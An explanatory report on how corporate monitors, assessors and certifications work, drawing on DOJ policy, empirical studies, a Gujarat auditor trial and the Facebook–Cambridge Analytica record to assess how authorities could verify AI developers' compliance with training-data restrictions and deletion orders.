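# What corporate monitorship records teach about verifying AI developers' compliance with training restrictions

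## Corporate monitors and restrictions on AI training

Courts and regulators have begun to bar companies from training AI models on certain data, and in some cases to order them to destroy models they have already built. Someone then has to check that the companies comply. For other kinds of corporate misconduct, American authorities have often given that job to a corporate monitor, an independent outsider who checks whether a company is following a settlement or court order and reports to the authority that obtained it, usually at the company's expense. Whether this arrangement can work for AI depends partly on how monitors operate and partly on what training does with data.

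### Where monitors come from and whom they answer to

Judges used outsiders in this way before prosecutors did. Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, trace the practice to lawsuits over prisons, schools and police departments. Those suits often ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enforces as a court order, and the judge appointed someone to watch the institution carry it out. Federal prosecutors later used similar trustees to rid labour unions of mob control. The first modern corporate case was Prudential Securities in 1994, according to *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License*, a note in the Texas Law Review. When Ford and Hess wrote, the Justice Department had imposed at least 44 monitorships on companies, almost all since 2003.

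Many of these appointments come from agreements that spare the company a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the government files charges in court but does not pursue them while the company keeps its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, it files no charges, and the parties keep the agreement themselves instead of filing it with a court. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), a Justice Department memo that still underlies federal practice, draws this distinction. A company that pleads guilty can also get a monitor, as Volkswagen did in 2017 after cheating on diesel emissions tests. In criminal antitrust cases, prosecutors sometimes recommend a candidate to the court or its Probation Office (Assefi, 2025, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases*). Civil suits produce monitors too,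 and the department's guidance on civil settlements treats any third party whose job is to check the other side's compliance as a monitor, even if the settlement calls that person a "trustee" or an "auditor".

The company usually has a large say in who becomes its monitor. Morford left the method open, so the company could pick a candidate subject to a government veto or choose from a government list of at least three names. Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) sets the current rule for the department's Criminal Division. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview them all and recommend one, a standing committee votes, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. Prosecutors may propose their own candidates if the company seems unwilling or unable to propose acceptable ones.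 Each candidate must certify that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no other tie to it. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends, whereas Morford had asked for one year.

The company also pays the monitor, although it is not the monitor's client and cannot go to the monitor for legal advice. Galeotti added requirements that every agreement cap the monitor's hourly rate and that the monitor submit a budget for the whole job with the first work plan. The Criminal Division must give written permission to exceed an approved amount. That could matter a good deal for AI, because a monitor may find out only halfway through that testing a model properly requires specialists or a lot of computing time.

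Monitors mostly produce written reports, which usually go to both the government and the company. The reports cover what the monitor did, whether the company is complying, and what it should change. The company may reject a recommendation, but the government then learns of the refusal and the reasons for it, and may count it against the company. Monitors can report some matters to the government alone. Morford's examples include misconduct by senior management and obstruction of justice. The public often never sees the reports. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, the law professor Veronica Root Martinez lists this secrecy among the standing complaints about monitorships, along with their cost and the risk of cronyism in selection. She also points out that most monitors are still lawyers and former prosecutors, even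 when the company's failure was in engineering.

An assessor is an outside firm that reviews a company's compliance programme at set intervals, as under the privacy orders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. It typically examines whether the company's controls exist and operate as they should, then gives a written opinion. A monitor has wider powers to follow a problem through the company, press for changes and report suspicions to the government.

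Often no outsider checks compliance, and the company instead provides a certification, which is its own signed or sworn statement that it has complied. Galeotti's memo requires company leaders to certify at the end of an agreement, under penalty of law, that they have an effective compliance programme in place. It also directs prosecutors to consider what a monitor would add to that, and they frequently decide that it would not add enough. According to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*, the department's Fraud Section was overseeing the compliance programmes of 39 companies, of which 33 reported on themselves and six had monitors.

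### How training turns data into weights

An AI model is a very long formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. To train it, a developer first sets the weights at random, then feeds in an example from the training data, measures the error in the model's output, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Each step replaces a weight w with w − η·g, where g is the rate at which the error changes as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Developers of large language models repeat this over trillions of words, adjusting billions of weights or more.

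A model with a single weight shows why deleting a file of training data doesn't change the trained model. A hypothetical company estimates house prices by multiplying floor area by a weight w. It trains the model on three sales of 100-square-metre houses, two for $200,000 and one for $320,000. If w starts at 500, the first estimate is $50,000, far too low, so training raises w. It settles at 2,400, where the model overestimates each of the cheaper houses by $40,000 and underestimates the more expensive one by $80,000, so the errors cancel.

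Suppose the company had no right to use the $320,000 record and deletes it. The weight w stays at 2,400, because training used the record only to adjust w and the finished model runs without it. Training on only the two permitted sales would have given a weight of 2,000. The sure way to get 2,000 is to retrain from scratch, which means starting again from random weights without the prohibited data. Developers can also try unlearning, which means changing the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the record. An outsider who sees only the 2,400 cannot tell which sales produced it, because two permitted sales at $240,000 each would have given the same figure. In a real model, one record's influence is spread thinly over a vast number of weights, and nobody can identify it by inspecting them.

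What a model has learned can also pass into derived models, which developers build by training the original model further or by using its outputs as training data. If the house-price company runs its model on ten thousand unsold houses and trains a second model on the estimates, the second model also arrives at 2,400, even though its training data doesn't include the $320,000 sale.

### Three kinds of training restriction

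A training restriction is a binding rule about which data a developer may use to train a model, or about what the trained model may be able to do. The simplest version forbids future training on certain data. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, accepted such limits in an antitrust settlement, with a monitor to check its compliance.

A deletion order requires a company to destroy data it already holds, and sometimes the models built with it. In 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app called Ever, over its use of customers' pictures for face recognition. According to the JOLT Digest, the company had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face data of users who had not agreed to face recognition, and the models. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote the definition of those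 models, which covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information". Under that wording, a model must be deleted even if biometric information made up only a small share of its training data. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model trained only on the outputs of another model that was built with the face data, and a monitor would need an answer before starting work.

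The remaining kind of restriction limits what a model can do, regardless of what it was trained on. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes a March 2026 ruling on Grok, an X.AI chatbot that users of the social network X had been using to undress people in photographs. X and X.AI argued that they had installed safeguards, including filters that reject certain requests. Offlimits, the Dutch centre for online abuse that brought the case, answered with screenshots showing that Grok could still produce sexualised images of real people. The court banned the practice where the people depicted live in the Netherlands and have not consented, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. It did not appoint a monitor. The companies themselves must confirm in writing to Offlimits how they have complied.

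The European Union has since put a similar rule into general law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if its design or training makes them foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent them. A provider may therefore be able to comply by adding a good enough filter, without changing the model's weights. Anyone checking compliance with a capability restriction first has to know whether the rule requires the model itself to lack the capability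 or only requires the product to prevent its use.

### Four questions for the monitor

"Did the company comply?" breaks up into several questions, which call for different evidence:

1. Are the files gone?
2. Did the developer use the data to train this model, or any model derived from it?
3. Does the model still hold what the data gave it?
4. Will all this stay true of later models?

In the house-price example, a monitor could search every disk and backup and find no copy of the $320,000 sale, even though the company trained on it. The company's disks would then look exactly like those of a rival that collected the same record but never used it. The model would still show the record's effect, with a weight w of 2,400 instead of 2,000. If the company buys new sales data next quarter that includes the same house and trains a later model on it, w will rise again.

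A company can also train a model on prohibited data without the model retaining any trace of it. If the prohibited house had sold for $200,000 like the others, training on it would still have broken the ban, but w would be 2,000 with or without it. No test of the model could reveal the breach. A monitor would have to find it in the training record, which is the data, code, settings and saved intermediate weights that an outsider can use to check a training run.

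Using the usual corporate monitorship unchanged would create two problems. First, Morford wrote that a monitor's mandate is "not to investigate historical misconduct", though knowing about it may help. The monitor in his memo assesses whether the company is likely to offend again. But whether a developer trained on certain data is a question about the past, and the model may still be in daily use, so if the monitor is meant to answer that question, the order should say so. Second, deleting prohibited data promptly can destroy evidence. Once every copy is gone, the monitor can't compare the data with the training record or test the model on it, unless someone outside the company's product teams has kept a sealed copy or at least a list of its contents.

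### Independence, access and duration

Three terms of a monitor's appointment always affect how far an authority can rely on the monitor's answers.

A monitor's independence depends on who chose the monitor, who pays, and what ties the monitor and the company had before or hope to have afterwards. The danger is capture, where the monitor drifts towards the interests of the company being checked. This can happen without bad faith, because a monitor works closely with the company's staff for years and may later want to be on another company's list of candidates.

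The access a monitor needs depends on what it has to verify. Reading policies and interviewing staff may be enough to establish that a company has a deletion procedure, but confirming that the files are gone requires inspecting the storage systems. The monitor needs the training record to learn whether the developer used the data, and the model itself, perhaps including its weights, to learn what the model retains. A company may resist each request on grounds of trade secrecy, legal privilege or security.

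The length of a monitorship matters because it determines whether the monitor is present when a breach could happen. Ford and Hess put the usual term at 18 to 36 months. Fresenius, a dialysis company that had paid bribes in more than seventeen countries, had to keep a monitor for two years and then report on itself for another. An AI developer can train and release several models in that time, and can train more after the monitor leaves. Morford advised that most agreements should let the government extend the term if the company has not met its obligations, and should allow the term to end early if circumstances change enough to make a monitor unnecessary. In 2025 the Justice Department ended several monitorships early, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026).

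## What 193 prosecution settlements show about monitors

Companies commit fewer violations while a monitor is on site and return to roughly their earlier rate after the monitor leaves. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) bases this finding on 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Fifty-nine of the agreements, or 31%, required a monitor, who stayed for 31 months on average. The researchers knew of no earlier test of whether monitors reduce later lawbreaking, and most claims about monitors rested on anecdote or theory.

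### Comparing companies with and without monitors

The researchers counted violations using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties that the non-profit group Good Jobs First compiles from 47 federal agencies. The sampled companies had 8,820 violations from 2000 to 2019, or about 46 each. More than 60% of these broke employment or environmental rules, but only seven of the 193 agreements dealt with those subjects. The agreements most often concerned foreign bribery. So the study largely measures whether companies given a monitor for offenses such as bribery paid fewer penalties for offenses such as unsafe workplaces.

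Gallo and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in violations at monitored companies with the change at companies that signed agreements without a monitor. Looking only at monitored companies before and after their agreements would mislead, because any company that has just escaped prosecution has reason to behave. Suppose violations fall from 10 a year to 9 at monitored companies and rise from 10 to 12 at the others. The monitored companies would presumably have reached 12 too, so the estimated effect of the monitor is a reduction from 12 to 9, or 25%. This estimate is valid only if violations in the two groups were following similar trends before the agreements, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in those years.

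The model uses the logarithm of each company's yearly violations and controls for the company's usual level, changes that affected all companies in a given year, and characteristics such as size, debt and profitability. A coefficient b corresponds to a proportional change in violations of about e^b − 1. While the agreements ran, the coefficient for monitored companies was between −0.193 and −0.288, depending on which other terms of the agreement the model included, which corresponds to a reduction of about 18% to 25%.

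Prosecutors don't hand out monitors evenly, however. The monitored companies had paid larger penalties, and 78% of them had to make changes to their boards, against 40% of the rest. A company that had disclosed its own wrongdoing was about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison in three ways that made the two groups more alike. They grouped companies by characteristics such as size and penalty, then reweighted the sample so that the groups matched on average, and finally matched agreements whose compliance requirements had similar wording. Their coefficients convert to these changes in violations:

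| Comparison | While the agreement ran | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% fewer | 3–10% fewer |
| Grouped by size, penalty and governance | 23–25% fewer | 10–14% fewer |
| Reweighted to match on average | 25–32% fewer | from 9% fewer to 2% more |
| Matched on the agreement's wording | 18–19% fewer | 1–2% fewer |

None of the estimates in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero.

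Gallo and colleagues convert their main result into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which is 18% to 25% of the average of 46. But that average covers 20 years, and the average monitor stayed for only 31 months. At the average rate, a company would have about six violations in 31 months, so a reduction of 18% to 25% during the monitor's stay would be one or two violations.

### Other explanations for the drop

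Matching accounts only for differences that the researchers could measure. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. They also point out that the use of monitors has depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with the company. Both points support the finding, but prosecutors still chose which companies got monitors rather than assigning them at random.

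The data also include only violations that an agency detected and penalised. If agencies paid less attention to a company while it had a monitor, recorded violations would fall and then rise again even if the company's conduct never changed. The researchers tested this using Environmental Protection Agency inspections and found no significant drop at monitored companies, but the test is weak. Among companies that the agency had ever inspected, the estimate corresponds to about 23% fewer inspections during the agreement, which is close to the size of the drop in violations, and the data are too noisy to tell whether that decline is real. Monitors could also bias the count upward by uncovering hidden violations.

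Violations of training restrictions are harder to detect. An underpaid worker can complain to the Labor Department, but hardly anyone outside an AI company could notice that it had used a prohibited dataset in a training run. The study also does not test whether the monitors' reports to prosecutors were accurate, and an authority enforcing a training restriction would depend on accurate reports.

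### Lasting effects and costs

To find out how monitors might change a company, Gallo and colleagues analysed the unscripted question-and-answer part of executives' calls with investors. They used machine learning to find words that appear in similar contexts to "ethics" and "compliance", then measured how often executives used them. This measure rose by 24% to 28% at monitored companies during the agreements. They conclude that the improvement did not last, but their estimate for the years after the monitor left is slightly higher than the one for the monitor's stay (0.273 against 0.261 in one version), though less precise, so their data can't settle whether the improvement faded. The measure also covers only what executives tell investors, not what engineers do with a dataset.

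Monitored companies showed more lasting improvement on this measure when their monitor had previous experience or stayed longer. These companies did not have significantly fewer violations, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Only about a quarter of the monitors had previous experience. This is some evidence for appointing experienced monitors and keeping them longer, but prosecutors may set different terms for different kinds of company, which could also explain the difference in improvement.

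Monitors' fees are rarely public, so the researchers estimated costs from press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers. They put the average monitorship at $30 million to $50 million, or about 2% of the average company's net income, and found one that reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own fees would make up $8 million to $11 million of the average, assuming full-time work at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. The rest pays for the monitor's team, which can include lawyers, forensic accountants and compliance consultants.

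Monitorships may also reduce innovation. After their monitors left, companies applied for fewer patents than the comparison group did. The coefficient implies a drop of about 43%, although Gallo and colleagues describe it as 43 patents. The estimated economic value of the companies' patents fell by 56% relative to the comparison group. Both results are barely statistically significant at the loosest conventional level. The researchers suggest that companies under a monitor avoid risky projects, and they also found lower research spending during the agreements.

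### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether outside auditors tell the truth when the company they check pays them. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory normally hires its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while auditing a typical textile plant properly cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

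The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

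Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were suspiciously close to it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

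A corporate monitor is in a stronger position than these auditors were. The auditors spent about three days a year at each plant and depended on repeat business, and the regulator barely looked at their reports. A monitor works with a company for years under a fixed appointment, and prosecutors can act on what the monitor finds. But the company still pays the monitor and usually nominates the candidates, so the risk of capture remains.

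Monitorships also usually lack repeat checks like Gujarat's, in which a second team tests a sample of the first team's findings. Such checks could work better for AI models than for factories. A factory's emissions change from week to week, so two honest readings can differ, but a second team could run the same test on an identical saved copy of a model's weights. The company would have to preserve that copy and give both teams access to it.

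Letting the government choose the monitor doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Todd Haugh and Hui Chen describe the case of Zimmer, a medical device maker that prosecutors had investigated for paying kickbacks to doctors. Chris Christie, then the federal prosecutor for New Jersey, gave the monitorship without bidding to the firm of John Ashcroft, under whom he had served at the Justice Department. Ashcroft's firm billed $7.5 million in its first five months and between $28 million and $52 million in total. Zimmer later got a second monitor for bribing foreign officials, and a third after it violated the agreement that settled the bribery case. Random assignment from a pool of qualified candidates would have prevented favouritism by either the company or the prosecutor.

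Haugh and Chen also argue that nobody has defined what a successful monitorship is. They want monitors to measure employees' behaviour at the start and again after making changes, and they would tie monitors' pay to the results. Such a scheme would need care under a training restriction, because a monitor who earns more when the company appears to comply has a reason not to find violations. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by rewarding accurate readings, whatever they showed.

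### Secret reports

Researchers have to rely on data such as penalties partly because they can't read most monitors' reports. According to Gallo and colleagues, the government and companies never publish most of them, and the published ones are often heavily redacted. In Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023), Veronica Root Martinez reviews the usual reasons for keeping reports private. Reports may contain trade secrets or customer information, and employees may be less open with a monitor if they expect publication. Some people argue that the public doesn't need the reports because the government already acts on its behalf. Companies also fear that the findings will help people sue them.

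Martinez proposes that each monitor write a second, short report for the public when the job ends. It would explain what the monitor and the company did and whether people should now trust the company. The report would name the monitor, who would attest that it is true, and both the company and the agency would post it on their websites. She would prefer that Congress require this but thinks that unlikely, so she suggests using securities disclosure rules and a government-wide policy from the Office of Management and Budget. Courts are less likely to help, because appeals courts have mostly rejected trial judges' attempts to intervene in these agreements.

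Martinez doesn't want the government to publish the existing reports. If it did, she expects that monitors would change them substantially or switch to oral briefings, which no law prevents. The full reports also tend to be too long and technical for most readers. Volkswagen's monitor did produce public reports, because the company's criminal settlement required them, but Martinez would have preferred shorter ones.

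A public report on an AI developer would be most useful if it listed the models the monitor tested, the records the monitor saw and anything the company refused to hand over. Outside experts could then judge how much to trust the monitor's conclusion without seeing the training data themselves. But a report published only at the end of the monitorship would be too late for some purposes, because the company might already have released several models.

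### Changes in policy and early terminations

The Justice Department has changed its policy on monitors several times. Morford's 2008 memo gave prosecutors little guidance on when to require a monitor, and under President Obama about a third of prosecution agreements required one. In 2018, under President Trump, Brian Benczkowski told the Criminal Division in a memo that many cases would not need a monitor. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general under President Biden, took a more favorable view in 2021, calling monitors "an effective means of reducing the risk of repeat misconduct".

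In spring 2025 the Justice Department paused existing monitorships while it reviewed them, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche had ordered the review as part of a wider look at the Biden administration's decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. Around the time the review began, the department ended two three-year monitorships early at the mining company Glencore, which had settled bribery and market manipulation charges in 2022, as Jarvis (2025) reported on 21 March in *DOJ Ends Glencore Monitorships Under Bribery Deal Early*. A Glencore spokesman said the company had made significant progress on compliance over the previous two years, according to Global Relay's *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore’s monitorship early*. But in April,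 Lynch and Prentice (2025) reported in *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty* that the department would keep the monitors at those two companies, a Canadian bank and a military housing company.

Galeotti's memo followed in May 2025. Before requiring a monitor, Criminal Division prosecutors must now consider whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects American interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company well enough, how much the company has already improved its compliance programme, and whether it can test its own controls. If they do require a monitor, the cost must be proportionate to the crime and to the company's profits and size. The monitor, the company and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against "monitor overreach".

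Under these criteria, an AI developer could argue against a monitor by showing that it already tests its own models and data controls. The argument would be weaker if the developer had broken an earlier promise to delete data, or if no regulator had the power to inspect its training records.

New monitorships in criminal cases have become rare. The Fraud Section's market-fraud unit imposed none in 2024 and one in 2025, and Mondaq's *Building trust from day one* predicts that the Justice Department's total will stay very low in the coming years. Civil cases may be different. Owen (2026) argues in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* that the Criminal Division's concerns largely don't apply to civil antitrust enforcement, the source of RealPage's monitor. The government has also been winding down much older supervision. In September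 2026 a federal judge approved a deal to ease the Teamsters union's federal oversight, which began decades ago as an effort to root out organised crime, according to Law360's *Teamsters Set To Shed Federal Monitors After Judge's OK*.

The main argument for ending a monitorship early is cost. Gallo and colleagues estimate that an average monitorship costs the company $1 million to $1.6 million a month. The remaining months may achieve little if the company has already fixed the problem, and their study found no reliable reduction in violations after monitors leave. Companies also complain of scope creep, where a monitor moves on to matters outside the original case. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, was assigned a monitor after a securities fraud case. The monitor uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. The public still had a clear interest in learning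 of those violations.

The same study gives a reason to let monitors finish their terms. If violations fall only while the monitor is on site, ending the monitorship early loses part of the benefit. This matters even more for a training restriction, because developers keep training new models. Early endings are also hard to assess because the monitors' reports are secret. Glencore said it had earned its release, but outsiders cannot check that against what its monitors found.

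## Facebook's privacy assessors and the Cambridge Analytica deletion promises

For most of the 2010s, the FTC relied on an outside assessor to tell it whether Facebook was protecting its users' privacy. The arrangement came from the settlement of a complaint that Facebook had let app developers see information that users thought they had restricted, and had kept photos and videos accessible after users deleted their accounts. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* recounts that the resulting 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an independent firm assess it every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

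### What PwC reported and what Facebook knew

PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During that period, in December 2015, the Guardian had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data from Facebook profiles. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had collected the data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected their friends' data, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

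Facebook's rules prohibited developers from selling or passing on such data. The company removed the app and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but it didn't tell the affected users until 2018. The Securities and Exchange Commission later charged Facebook with telling investors that misuse of user data was only a possibility for more than two years after the company had discovered a real case. Facebook paid $100 million to settle.

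It is not publicly known whether Facebook told PwC. Either PwC knew and still judged the controls effective, or it missed a problem that a national newspaper had already reported.

FTC staff missed this gap in PwC's work but noticed another. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the agency's emails about the assessments. In them, staff complained that the 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with its acquisitions' effect on privacy. Staff raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. The agency announced a new investigation of Facebook only in March 2018, after Cambridge Analytica had become front-page news.

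### How an attestation works

The kind of check PwC performed helps explain its favourable opinion. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, examined the public versions of the assessments of Facebook and of Google, which was under a similar order. FTC officials had promised thorough checks. David Vladeck, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. But the orders required only an "assessment" that followed accepted professional standards, and both companies chose a type called an attestation.

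In an attestation, the company's management writes assertions about its own programme, including the criteria for judging it. Management also lists its controls, the procedures meant to meet those criteria. The assessor then tests the controls and gives an opinion on whether they worked as management described. PwC's report stated that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria (assertions)". The accounting profession had published detailed privacy criteria that Facebook could have used, but Gray found that the companies' own checklists did not resemble them at all.

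The tests can also be undemanding. An "inquiry" test may consist of asking employees whether management's assertions are true. Google's assessor examined seven broad points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees assigned to it. Gray quotes a security expert on the limits of such tests: an assessor checks whether an organisation has a strong password policy, while a security auditor tries to create an account with a weak password.

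Suppose Facebook had listed as a control that, whenever a developer misuses data, it obtains a signed statement that the developer has deleted the data. An assessor could find a signature in every file and report that the control works, without checking whether any developer had deleted anything. An attestation of an AI developer could fail in the same way. If management's control is that engineers need approval for each new dataset, an assessor can count approval forms without searching the training data.

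Gray worked from heavily redacted reports, so PwC may have run tests that she couldn't see. But she argues that the profession's rules gave the FTC grounds to object, because an assessor may not leave out factors that would change the conclusion. As far as she could tell, neither assessment traced where users' information went inside or outside the company, which is usually the central step in a privacy audit. Doing so might have led PwC to look at app developers.

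The FTC could also have investigated the companies itself. Its orders required them to keep any material that called their compliance into question and to answer the agency's inquiries within ten days. A weak assessment may protect a company from such scrutiny. In a 2015 dissent, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

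### The assurances that Facebook accepted

Facebook dealt with Cambridge Analytica mainly by collecting promises. In written answers to US senators in June 2018, the company listed them:

| Date | Who gave the assurance | What they gave Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Cambridge Analytica | Written confirmation that it had deleted the data and had no backups on its server |
| June 2016 | Kogan, for himself and his company | Signed certifications, with a list of others who had received data |
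| July 2016 | A representative of the University of Toronto, where a researcher had received data | Certification of deletion |
| August 2016 | Eunoia, a company founded by Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee | Certification of deletion |
| September 2016 | Lawyers for SCL, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate | Statement that SCL had deleted the data and anything derived from it |
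| April 2017 | Alexander Nix, for SCL | Signed certification of deletion |

Facebook waited six months for Kogan's list of the people and companies that had received data. SCL signed a formal certification nearly two months after the end of the period that PwC assessed. Every assurance that the data had been deleted came from someone who would have been in trouble if it had not been.

Facebook did not send forensic investigators to Cambridge Analytica's London office until March 2018, when newspapers were reporting that copies of the data had survived. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked them to leave because it was about to search the office itself. It then seized Cambridge Analytica's equipment under a warrant.

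In a progress report that July, the ICO described signs that copies of at least some of the data had reached other parties and systems, which it said might call the accuracy of the deletion certificates into question. It fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, partly because the company had not done enough after December 2015 to make sure those holding the data deleted it. Facebook later paid without admitting liability. The FTC went further in its 2019 complaint against Cambridge Analytica, alleging that others still held the data or models based on it. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest the case, and the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and everything derived from it. The official record gives good reason to doubt the certificates, but neither regulator published a full account of which copies or models survived.

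The models matter because Cambridge Analytica bought more than raw profiles. According to the FTC, Kogan's company used people's quiz answers and Facebook "likes" to train an algorithm that predicted personality. The company then scored the app's users and their friends, matched the scores to American voter records and passed the matched scores to Cambridge Analytica. Someone could delete every "like" and still have the scores and the algorithm. Facebook asked some recipients to certify that they had also deleted derived data, but it had no way to check this without inspecting their computers.

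Courts are still penalizing Facebook, now called Meta, over the episode. In March 2026, a California judge ordered it to pay $50 million and accept controls on how it shares user data with app developers, according to PPC Land's *California court signs 50m Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls* (2026). In October, a New Mexico judge ruled that it must pay $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy, including after the scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

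### A stricter order and a more critical assessor

In 2019 the Justice Department sued Facebook for violating the 2012 order. One of the claims was that Facebook's privacy programme, which PwC had approved, was not reasonably designed to address privacy risks. Facebook settled for $5 billion and agreed to a new order, which took effect in April 2020.

The new order fixed several of the weaknesses that Gray had described. In announcing the settlement, the FTC said the assessor would have to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. The order barred Facebook from misleading the assessor and let the FTC approve or remove whoever held the job. Facebook still chose the assessor. It picked Protiviti, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department and FTC staff approved the choice.

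Protiviti's first report covered the six months from October 2020 to April 2021. It found that "the key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but that their maturity and completeness varied and "substantial additional work" was necessary. The FTC supports its summary of the gaps with more than a thousand numbered paragraphs of findings, although redactions hide nearly all the details from the public. Some of the gaps concerned Facebook's oversight of outside developers, the area that had led to the earlier case. Others concerned the handling of data up to its deletion. Under the order, once a user deletes information, Facebook has 120 days to delete it from its servers or remove whatever links it to that user.

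Protiviti was a different firm assessing a newly rebuilt programme, so the stricter terms may not fully explain the contrast with PwC. But the contrast shows that a company can choose and pay its assessor and still get an unwelcome report.

In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to argue that Meta had broken the 2020 order. It also cited two problems that Protiviti's report had not revealed. Facebook had said it would cut off apps' access to users' private information after 90 days of inactivity, but some apps kept receiving it. Coding errors in Messenger Kids, a messaging service for children under 13, had also let some children talk to people their parents hadn't approved.

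The agency ordered Meta to show cause why it should not tighten the order again. One proposal would stop Meta from profiting from data it collects from anyone under 18, including by "enriching its own data models and algorithms", even after the person becomes an adult. That would be a training restriction on one of the world's largest AI developers. Another would bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would give the assessor much more power, but Meta would also have a much stronger reason to pressure the assessor into reporting no gaps.

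### Meta's reply and the fight over jurisdiction

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* called the FTC's action "a political stunt". The company pointed out that Protiviti's report covered only the first six months of a 20-year order, and that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to report on the following two years. It said Protiviti had called the programme "appropriately comprehensive" and that the gaps were to be expected in a new programme of that size. Meta also said it had found the coding errors itself, fixed them and told the FTC.

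The complaint about timing is reasonable, because the findings were nearly two years old and Meta says it had worked on the gaps since then. It is harder to judge whether the gaps were serious, because Meta and the FTC each quoted the parts of the report that suited them, and the redactions prevent anyone else from checking which reading is fairer.

Meta tried to stop the FTC from reopening its privacy probe by asking Timothy Kelly, the federal judge who had approved the 2020 settlement, to rule that only a court could change the agreement. Kelly ruled that he had no continuing jurisdiction over it. Meta also sued on constitutional grounds, arguing that the FTC should not be both investigator and judge, according to KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says*. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, refused to delay the FTC's proceeding while that suit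 was pending, noting that Meta had agreed to the 2020 order and waived its right to challenge it.

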